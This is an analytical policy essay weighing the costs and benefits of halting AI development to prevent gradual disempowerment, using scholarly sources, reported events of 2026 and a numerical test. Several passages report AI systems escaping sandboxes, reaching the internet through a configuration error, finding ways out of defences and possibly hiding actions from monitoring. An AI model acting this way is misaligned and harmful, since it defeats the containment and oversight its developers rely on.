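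Competition threatens all of these measures. Hammer Co. can afford human managers only if its rivals have them too. Governments face the same pressure. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large multinational companies, but in 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules after the US government objected.

Competitive pressure between countries varies a great deal by sector, however. Many countries have used juries for centuries, even though juries are slow and expensive, because no country loses its criminal trials to a faster foreign court. Rules requiring human judges, teachers or benefits officers could last in the same way if voters were willing to pay for them. Similar rules would be much harder to keep in export industries, finance and war.

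Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who considers a pause in development impossible should be even more pessimistic about controlling deployment, which he calls "a way harder problem". Only a few companies train frontier models, but to control deployment, governments would have to restrain millions of users in every country, each of whom can gain by using AI more.

This argument is convincing when applied to an attempt to stop deployment everywhere, but narrower measures can still work if some people cheat. If 5 per cent of employers break a rule requiring human decisions, the rule still protects people at the other 95 per cent. By contrast, a halt could fail completely if one country secretly trained a far more capable model.

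How long an imperfectly enforced rule lasts depends on how much firms gain by breaking it. Suppose the rule-breakers start with 5 per cent of the economy and grow by 10 per cent a year, while other firms grow by 2 per cent. The rule-breakers would need about 39 years to reach half of the economy, and a government could catch many of them in that time. If they grew by 50 per cent a year, they would need fewer than eight years. The case for narrower measures is therefore strongest if AI gives its heaviest users only a modest advantage, but Mowshowitz expects a very large one.

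### Why it gets harder to go back

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Jedlička makes the same point, without naming the dilemma, about fossil fuels and the combustion engine, which had become deeply entrenched before their effect on the climate was clear.

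A tax office that starts using AI to check returns could stop at any time in the first year, but it would have no reason to if the system worked well. Ten years later, the experienced inspectors may have retired and the office may have trained nobody to replace them. Parliament may also have passed tax laws so complicated that only AI can apply them. If people then discovered that the system treated some taxpayers unfairly, the office would have to train new inspectors before switching it off, and Parliament might have to simplify the law.

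Under this dilemma, people who want to halt AI now are acting when they know least about the harm, while those who want to wait will be acting when change is hardest. Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to correct later. For the tax office, this would mean keeping enough trained inspectors to run the system without AI, and keeping tax law simple enough for them to administer. The office would save less money, but it would not have to guess in advance what might go wrong.

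Krueger believes that stopping AI gets harder every day, because the companies grow richer, researchers learn more, chips and data centres multiply, and society relies on AI for more things. Stopping also takes time, since the American government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and then bring in other countries. Some AI safety researchers would rather keep building until the danger is clearer, so that they have better models to study. Krueger replies that they would have to know where the danger begins, stop before reaching it, and make sure that nobody removed the means of stopping in the meantime, and he doubts they would manage any of these.

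Economic trends support Krueger's view that the overall chance of getting a halt falls every year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so many more investors now stand to lose from a halt. But stopping probably became easier politically in 2026, as legislators proposed bans and most heads of the leading companies supported pacing. Krueger may therefore be right about the difficulty of enforcing a halt but wrong that the overall chance of getting one is falling.

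Rivalry with China may leave more room to delay a halt than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. An American slowdown would give them less to learn from, so it would slow them too. The United States could probably pause briefly without losing its lead, even if it waited before starting. But Lifland thinks making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably a deal with China. The time needed to negotiate one is a good argument for starting talks early, even if a halt can wait.

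### What the events of 2026 show

So far, AI seems to be spreading slowly enough to leave time for correction. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. At that pace, half would be using it in a little under five years. But a count of firms doesn't show how much work each one hands over to AI. A survey like this would have missed the change at Anthropic, which would have counted as a user throughout the six months in which Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research.

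The American government showed in June that it can act very quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers then used the model to get information on carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day. Fable returned on 1 July with tighter limits on cybersecurity questions. No government's action had previously led a company to suspend general access to a model.

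In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about the dangers of AI, calls the ban a "clown show" carried out for bad reasons, but welcomes it as proof that a government can pause AI. The ban did prove that a government can act, but it is much weaker evidence that people could reverse a long dependence on AI, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Shapira said he would be happy to go back to an older Claude model for his work, but a hospital that had organised its wards around Fable for ten years could not have gone back so easily.

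The government also acted without much agreement. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the weakness behind it was minor and common to other models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to follow a clear legal process. A surprise order can work for three weeks, but keeping restrictions in place for years against the wishes of companies and customers would take far more public support.

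OpenAI paused training twice after incidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The second came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found several ways out, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, and training resumed on 1 October.

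The September pause is a good example of rapid correction, but the conditions were easy. One company owned the whole system, and nobody disputed that the model should have stayed inside. Even then, outsiders could not be sure that the repairs had worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

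Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence that companies don't always wait for an incident before slowing down. UA.News reports that the company postponed the main stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, though the attack on Hugging Face had helped convince him the industry should slow down. Smaller research projects continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

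All of these episodes concerned hacking, escapes or the security of models. Each incident had a date and an identifiable system, and somebody could work out what had to be fixed. None of the pauses concerned people losing influence, and customers could keep using other models throughout. Amodei's proposed law would make intervention more regular, but it has the same focus. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, models would face compulsory tests in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A model could pass all of these tests and still replace most of the staff in a ministry.

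The events of 2026 therefore support the critics on one of the four steps, since they show that governments and companies can act fast when a problem is visible. They give little reason to think that anyone would notice a slow drift. Smoking is a better precedent for noticing slow harm, but researchers could count the deaths it caused, and no comparable count exists for lost influence. Reversing decisions also depends on still having trained people and alternative systems, as was the case when Fable disappeared.

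Slow harms could go uncorrected even during a halt, because organisations would go on building today's models into their work. A tax office, for example, could lose its last experienced inspector in the middle of a ten-year halt. A government could instead let development continue and require essential services to keep enough staff to run without AI. Such a rule would cost least now, before the staff have left, but it would be difficult to pass while everything still appears to be working.

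## Are the benefits lost in a halt out of proportion to the harm it would prevent?

Keeping a few trained inspectors in a tax office is cheap, but a halt would have much larger downsides because it would delay everything that only more capable AI could do. Some critics therefore reject premise 5, the claim that a halt would prevent the loss of influence without giving up too much. They object only to the halt, not to the gradual disempowerment thesis.

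### What AI has done and what it might do

The best evidence of what AI does for people comes from particular tasks. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, professionals wrote faster and better with ChatGPT. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI helped read the scans for half of them. Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in that half than in the other, with 44 per cent less reading (Hernström et al., 2025). Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, each of which might once have taken a laboratory years to determine.

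A halt would take none of this away, because existing models would stay in use. AlphaFold and the screening system are also specialised tools rather than frontier AI, so their makers could keep improving them unless the rules on chips were very broad.

The benefits lost in a halt are all projections, which differ enormously. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. But he counted only tasks that AI could already do or would soon be able to do, so his figure is a poor guide to what much more capable models would add. In the most extreme of Anthropic's economic scenarios, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Some growth models predict that AI able to replace workers would make the economy grow ten times faster. If growth rose from 2 to 20 per cent a year, the economy would be five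 times larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

The largest projected benefits are in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, so if more capable AI could cure most diseases and slow ageing, every year of delay would result in tens of millions of avoidable deaths, though nobody has shown that AI could do this. A new drug also takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients, partly because doctors have to observe its effects on people over time. A ten-year halt starting now would therefore mostly affect people who need treatment in the late 2030s and the 2040s.

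If governments had frozen AI at the level of GPT-4 in 2023, nobody would have had the models that led a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, or the agents that attacked Hugging Face. So far it is hard to point to longer lives or higher pay that the newer models have brought the public, but three years is a short time for such gains to appear.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

Some opponents of a halt compare pausing AI today with pausing electricity in 1880. Supporters of a pause often say that they welcome technology in general and are making one exception. The opponents reply that if AI can do people's work, this one exception would stop nearly all progress, because AI would soon produce most inventions and growth. Electricity was also only one technology among many in 1880, but electric motors, radio and computers all came to depend on it.

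The objection assumes that most of the value of AI lies in models nobody has built yet. A freeze on electrical engineering in 1880 would have been a disaster, since Edison's first power stations opened in 1882 and practical transformers came a few years later. A freeze in 1920 would have done much less harm, because generators and motors already worked well and factory owners were still learning how to use them. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity did little for productivity in American factories until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

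People disagree about which of these years AI resembles. One participant in a forum discussion of the comparison predicted that growth would exceed 5 per cent a year even if models stopped improving in 2027, because companies would adapt them to control robots. Another was very sceptical, partly because robots are often trained in computer simulations, so limits on chips would slow their training too.

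If today's models can already transform the economy, a halt gives up little but also prevents little displacement, whereas if they can't, it gives up a lot and might prevent a lot. Supporters therefore can't assume both that a halt would give up little because existing models are so good and that it would keep most people in their jobs. Opponents likewise can't count on enormous growth from AI that does nearly all the work while treating the loss of people's roles as far-fetched.

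### A test with numbers

A simple inequality can show what the disagreement depends on. A halt pays if

r × p × (1 − c) × L > B × T + q × V

The left side is the harm that the halt prevents, and the right side is the benefits lost in it. The values below are illustrative, not estimates. A value of 100 is the loss if people permanently lose control and, with it, everything they hoped for from the future.

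| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a harmful drift begins | 0.2 |
| c | Chance that people correct it | 0.8 or 0.3 |
| r | Share of the remaining risk that a halt removes | 0.5 |
| L | Loss if nobody corrects the drift | 100 |
| B | Benefit forgone in each year of the halt | 0.1 |
| T | Length of the halt in years | 10 |
| q | Chance that the halt never ends | 0.05 |
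| V | Loss if it never ends | 60 |

The expected loss from a halt is 0.1 × 10 for the ten years of delay plus 0.05 × 60 for the chance that the halt is permanent, which comes to 4. If c is 0.8, the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 100, or 2, so the halt isn't worth it. The gain equals the loss when c is 0.6 and rises to 7 when c is 0.3, which makes the halt worth it. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one has more faith in people's ability to correct a slow harm.

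Three-quarters of the loss comes from the small chance that the halt never ends. A V of 60 equals 600 years of benefits at 0.1 a year, which makes sense only if AI's yearly benefits would eventually be far larger than in the next decade. Someone who doubts this would use a lower V, which makes a halt easier to justify. Changing one value at a time gives the results below.

| Change | Cost | Gain if c = 0.8 | Gain if c = 0.3 | Does the halt pay? |
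|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 7 | Only if c = 0.3 |
| The halt is certain to end (q = 0) | 1 | 2 | 7 | Yes, either way |
| One chance in five that it never ends (q = 0.2) | 13 | 2 | 7 | No |
| The halt removes less of the risk (r = 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | No |
| People lose influence but live well (L = 20) | 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | No |
| Faster progress forgone (B = 0.5) | 8 | 2 | 7 | No |

The row for L shows how much depends on whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment. Someone who thinks it usually would, or who values self-government very highly, won't accept an L of 20.

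Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against trusting calculations that make catastrophic risks look precise. Its two authors have spent much of their careers studying predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they say that useful remedies are usually more readily available and less sweeping than the alarm suggests. Their warning about precision applies here because a government would choose T, but nobody has measured the other quantities. The inequality is more useful for showing which beliefs a conclusion requires than for deciding what to do.

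Their point about remedies reveals a gap in the test, which compares a halt only with no halt. Suppose that narrower measures, such as staffing rules and audits, would remove a fifth of the remaining risk and lose 0.5 in benefits. If c is 0.8, these measures would produce a net gain of 0.3, while a halt would produce a net loss of 2. If c is 0.3, the measures would gain 2.3 and a halt would gain 3. In this example, the narrower measures are much better than a halt if correction is easy and not much worse if it is hard.

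### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modelled a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone dies. Society chooses how long to use AI before stopping for good. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

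Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they already are. In the first year, using AI gains each person a tenth of a year's consumption but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Life is worth six years' consumption at that point, so the expected loss is 0.06 years' consumption, which is less than the gain, and society should continue. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer. After 40 years it is worth ten years' consumption, so the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop. By then people are 55 times as rich and have run a cumulative 33 per cent risk of extinction.

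The answer changes sharply if extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich. Under one standard version of this assumption, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run about a 4 per cent risk of extinction. Jones then considers AI that also halves death rates. In that case, even people who care little about extra wealth would accept an extinction risk of roughly a quarter or more, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

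Jones's results help explain why sensible people disagree about halting AI, but his model fits gradual disempowerment badly. In the model, stopping ends the danger at once, but after a real halt companies could keep replacing people with existing AI systems, so part of the danger would remain. The model also assumes that growth makes people richer, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a growing share of it to consist of AI systems building things for one another. If they are right, people would receive less of the benefit than the growth figures suggest.

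In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies often value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. This supports very large sacrifices to avoid extinction, but they could take the form of spending on safeguards while development continues, which is closer to pacing than to a halt.

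### If only people now alive count

Delay matters most to people who might die during it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers their interests in a paper on when to build superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, summarises the paper in an essay on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI. Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would make people's lives much longer and better. Each year of delay carries an ordinary risk that they die before it arrives, so waiting another year helps them only if it reduces the danger from superintelligence by more than that year's risk of death.

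Bostrom concludes that people now alive would generally gain from a delay of at most a few years, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, and would lose from a delay of a decade or more. This can hold even if superintelligence built without any delay would almost certainly kill everyone. On this view, if the risk stayed at 99 per cent however long developers waited, there would be no reason to wait, because waiting wouldn't improve anyone's chances.

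Carlsmith puts the ordinary risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year, since 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, B would be 0.75 on the scale of the test above, and the loss from a ten-year halt would be 7.5, not counting the chance that the halt never ended. That is more than the gain of 7 when c is 0.3. If superintelligence prevented only half the deaths, the loss from the delay would be 3.75.

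Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future people would be a glaring moral omission. For humanity as a whole, the relevant danger during a delay is extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, which gives the B of 0.1 in the table. He concludes that a slowdown of several years would probably be worthwhile if governments could start and stop it perfectly.

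*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, shows how far humanity's interest in delaying AGI can differ from an individual's. If the danger of deploying AGI falls by a tenth with each year of waiting, and other causes bring a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity should wait until the danger falls to about 1 per cent. Someone who cares only about their own survival and has a 0.75 per cent chance of dying each year should accept about 7 per cent. If the danger began at 20 per cent, humanity should wait about 28 years and the individual about ten.

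With gradual disempowerment, the gap between generations could be even wider. A 70-year-old with heart disease might get a cure long before AI took over the functions of the state, and so enjoy most of the benefit and suffer little of the harm. The reverse would be true for younger people and those not yet born. *Stop AI now* reports that many people in AI safety want to keep collecting the benefits until AI is clearly too dangerous, because they think it is "basically just great" until it kills everyone. It warns that by then there may be no "nexus" of control, meaning no person or institution able to stop AI. If so, the older generation's gains would have deprived the younger one of the ability to choose.

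*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, responds to the objection that a halt would cost people cures. It proposes preserving the brains of dying people in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and argues that this gives them a better chance than a superintelligence nobody can control. No preserved person has ever been revived, so many patients would find this poor consolation. A better point it makes is that, as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Many would refuse if the danger were imminent extinction, but more might accept if it were a slow loss of influence that their grandchildren had time to resist.

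### Would a halt ever end?

In the test, a halt is well worth having if it is certain to end, but never worth having if it has a 20 per cent chance of lasting forever. Some past moratoriums have ended and others have lasted. Biologists stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within about two years under new safety rules. In 2014 the United States stopped funding certain research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017. But many countries banned human cloning around the turn of the century, and there is little sign that they will allow it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month shutdown of its oldest reactors. It never reopened them, and it closed its last reactor in 2023. Japan also shut down its reactors but has since reopened some.

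The moratoriums on research ended because officials and scientists could specify precautions that made the work acceptable. A halt on disempowerment grounds would be harder to lift, because the danger comes from how a whole society uses AI and no laboratory precaution would remove it. Opponents also worry that capabilities would jump suddenly when development resumed, because companies could apply years of accumulated chips and ideas at once. Fear of that jump might lead governments to extend the halt, which would make the eventual jump larger. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that nobody proposes to halt development and then remove every limit. The plan for inference-only chips would also prevent companies from stockpiling training chips, though not ideas.

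In 2023, one critic of pausing guessed that there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance of laws that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This guess can't serve as a value for q, because laws without an end date can still end, and because it includes the chance of getting such laws at all.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason to expect a halt to last. The post attributes progress in AI to two forces, the steady fall in the price of computing and a huge increase in investment. Investment depends on momentum, so if a pause frightened investors away, it would be hard to bring them back. wolajacy expects a pause to cause an "AI winter", a long period with little money for research, and considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

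This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. If investment fell to a tenth of its present level and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same compute would become affordable again after about eight years. Adding eight years to T in the test raises the loss from 4 to 4.8, whereas doubling q to 0.1 would raise it to 7. The recovery would take longer if chip makers had stopped producing chips for training, as the inference-only plan requires. But somebody who cares only about people now alive should also worry about long delays, because a halt that outlasts those people is as bad for them as a permanent one.

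Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of an endless halt hard to understand. She compares it to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. In her view, people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also asks why anyone would think the present generation is so much better able to act than later ones that it has to settle the matter now.

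Grace is right that people would probably remember what they were missing. But Germany remembered how useful nuclear power was and still kept its reactors closed, because enough voters disliked them. During a halt, many people's jobs would depend on it, and they could vote to keep it. Her argument is also about AI that could cause a sudden disaster. A reader who thinks the only danger is a gradual loss of influence may not agree with her that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

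Some supporters of a halt hope it will be very long. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) describes a plan for a global pause that would ideally last for decades, during which people might look for ways to make AI safe or to "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Anyone who supports the second option has to show that a permanent halt is worth the benefits lost, because they would be choosing permanence rather than only risking it.

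Other designs would lower q. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving defends pauses by a single company that end if no rival follows. The company would move its researchers to alignment and product work rather than dismiss them, so it could restart quickly. A treaty could similarly lapse after ten years unless every major party renewed it. Supporters of a halt might fear that it would lapse too soon, but having it expire by default would remove much of the largest loss in the test.

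Critics sometimes argue both that countries would cheat on a halt and that it would last forever. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a permanent halt is unlikely if any country could grow rich by restarting. A halt could last for centuries only if someone had the power to stop every country from leaving it, and that power would be dangerous.

### Would a halt remove half the risk?

An r of 0.5 is generous. Suppose companies could carry out 60 per cent of the harmful displacement with existing models. A halt would then affect at most 40 per cent of the risk, and would only postpone that part unless people used the time to prepare. If there were an even chance that they did, r would be 0.2, and a halt would fail the test at either value of c. But if companies could do only a tenth of the damage with existing models and people used the time well, r might approach 0.9, and the gain would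 be 12.6 when c is 0.3.

Cheating could reduce r as well. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months (plausibly 5 to 14). If that continued during a halt, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the frozen frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could match it in about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects ideas to improve more slowly when fewer people work on them and experiments are harder to run. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous projects for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he is much less confident that it could do so for decades.

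William Fithian, one of the researchers behind the inference-only plan, told Nautilus that cheating on the necessary scale would be difficult. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Chips also leave a long trail of sales and tax records. A training run is therefore hard to hide now, but hiding one would become easier if better methods greatly reduced the number of chips required.

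Secret violations would do less to undermine a halt aimed at gradual disempowerment than one aimed at rogue AI. A single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while gradual disempowerment involves AI replacing people in many institutions. A secretly trained model could give a government a military advantage, but it can't replace the staff of thousands of offices and stay secret. Once companies began using it openly, other countries could respond.

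Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint doing more harm than good is that enforcing it could concentrate power. He is not very worried about this within a single country. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without building or owning any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or forbid new models without controlling them.

No neutral body has the same standing between rival countries. Inspectors would need to study each country's methods to let development continue safely, which raises the same fear of leaked secrets as Davidson's treaty example. Carlsmith sees pressure towards either a single international project or a dominant country that imposes the rules on everyone else. Preventing secret research into better algorithms would be worse still, because such research needs little equipment and stopping it might require close surveillance of scientists around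 the world. Democracies that slowed down more than their rivals could also lose their lead to governments that already ignore their citizens.

These side effects are a particular problem for a halt meant to preserve people's influence, because a powerful enforcement body could take some of that influence away. The test also leaves them out. If enforcement created a 1 per cent chance of a lasting world dictatorship, and that outcome also counted as a loss of 100, the halt's expected loss would rise from 4 to 5. The halt would then be worthwhile only if c were below 0.5.

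A dictatorship under a halt would still need people to work and carry out orders, assuming today's models couldn't replace them, so it might be easier to resist than one with more advanced AI. The effect of enforcement also depends on how it is designed. Registering chips and inspecting large data centres intrudes far less on ordinary people than monitoring researchers' conversations. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and setting expiry dates for their powers.

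### Carlsmith's case without misaligned AI

Carlsmith bases his argument on the danger of losing control to misaligned AI. He argues that in some realistic scenarios, alignment researchers will need more time than competition allows, and without restraint everyone will die or lose all power. He says that opponents who accept this but reject restraint are in effect planning to die in those scenarios. He guesses that other problems, such as mass unemployment, would strengthen the case for restraint, but he doesn't examine them in detail and warns that restraint could make some of them worse.

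*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The stakes that support a halt are much clearer on that assumption. If such a disaster were irreversible and a halt removed half the risk, the gain on the scale used here would be 25, far above the 4 lost by halting. Christiano wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue. But he is worried about a takeover that could come within a year, so somebody who fears only gradual disempowerment can't use his figure.

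Delay would also affect the risks of misalignment and gradual disempowerment differently. Carlsmith expects the first years of a slowdown to reduce the danger quickly, because researchers would start with the easiest unsolved problems in alignment and could use AI to help. By his figures, waiting is worthwhile if the danger falls by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. For gradual disempowerment, progress would mean things like spreading ownership, passing laws and keeping staff trained. Governments could do all of this during a halt, but they could also spend ten years arguing while companies handed more work to existing models. The danger might then be greater at the end of the halt than at the beginning.

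Carlsmith's hopes for international cooperation also depend partly on the kind of danger. He imagines two rival countries that each think extinction is 50 per cent likely if they rush to build superintelligence and 10 per cent likely if both go slowly. If one country is going slowly, the other gains little by rushing, because it would add 40 percentage points to its own risk of extinction. Each therefore has a reason to go slowly as long as it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

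Gradual disempowerment gives leaders weaker reasons to stop developing AI. A country that continued while its rival stopped could gain wealth and military strength within a few years. Its citizens might not lose their influence until later, and its rulers might never lose theirs. A ruler who expected this would want to break an agreement to halt even if the other side kept it. This situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a halt would depend more on inspections and penalties.

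Carlsmith's case for "building the brakes" holds up best. He proposes preparing the means to restrain AI in case stronger evidence shows that restraint is necessary. Governments could register chips, develop ways to verify what data centres are doing and begin talks about a treaty without giving up much of AI's benefit. These measures would also be useful if the danger turned out to be misaligned AI instead. If the danger were gradual disempowerment, though, governments would have to restrain AI while they still needed their citizens, because later they might gain more by not restraining it.
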